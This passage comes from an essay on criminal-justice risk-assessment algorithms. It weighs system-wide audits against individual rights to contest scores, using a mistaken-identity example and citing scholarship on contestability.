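But an auditor has to know what "better" means. Cox objects that supporters of better decisions tend to assume we already know, or that we can just pick a goal and build it into the machine. Two auditors who weigh needless jail and missed arrests differently could disagree about whether to keep the one-sided appeals in the earlier example, and more data wouldn't settle their disagreement. Human judges face the same uncertainty, but they can reconsider the goal in an unusual case more easily than a machine with a fixed goal can.

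### What an audit does for one person

Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people as high risk. Of these, 980 belong in that group, and 32 percent of them are arrested within a year. The other 20 were rated high risk only because their files contain the criminal record of someone with the same name, and 11 percent of them are arrested within a year. The arrest rate for the whole group is 31.6 percent. An auditor who expected 32 percent would have no reason to suspect a problem, since the margin of error for 1,000 people is nearly 3 percentage points.

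An auditor who checked files against court records would do better. A random sample of 200 would contain about four of the 20 mistaken files. If all 20 mistakes came from faulty software that matched files by name, the agency could search for the rest and correct them. But if clerks had made 20 separate mistakes, the audit would leave about 16 people with somebody else's record. It would also come too late for anyone who had already lost a job or a home.

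Huq says that an error in Catherine Taylor's case does not by itself show that anyone wronged her, and that the important question is whether the system was flawed. Still, accepting that unknown errors will happen is different from leaving an error in place after someone has pointed it out. Taylor could say who she was, and someone could check that without predicting her behaviour.

The idea that people should be able to correct their records is older than most of these tools. *Contestability and Law* traces it to a US government advisory committee set up in 1972, whose report became the basis for later privacy laws.

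In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge decisions in addition to system-wide regulation, so a system can have both appeals and audits. They classify such rights by whether the rights rely on precise rules or broad standards, and by whether they guarantee a procedure or a particular result. For example, a promise of "a fair opportunity to respond" is a broad procedural standard, while a requirement to delete any arrest that doesn't match the person's fingerprints is a precise rule about the result.

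A precise rule works well for factual errors. The agency could show each person the facts the tool used, let him dispute them, and recalculate the score after any correction. If he disputed an arrest, the official checking it would decide only whether it was his, so she could not repeat the federal probation officers' mistake of adding her own forecast. The corrections would mostly favor the person, because few people will report that an arrest is missing from their file, but each valid correction would still make the record more accurate.

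*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) treats contestability both as part of due process and as a way to discover systemic errors. Citron proposes that officials investigate the system instead of relying on each person to argue against it. If people could contest decisions and officials also investigated the system, one successful complaint could prompt an investigation that also helps people who never complained.

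Only someone with authority to depart from the score can take into account a change in a person's circumstances that the tool can't represent. Suppose a man has a long history of burglary and scores 13, which is high risk, but an accident last month left him unable to walk. Neither an audit nor a correction would help him, because his arrest record is accurate and the tool has no question about accidents.
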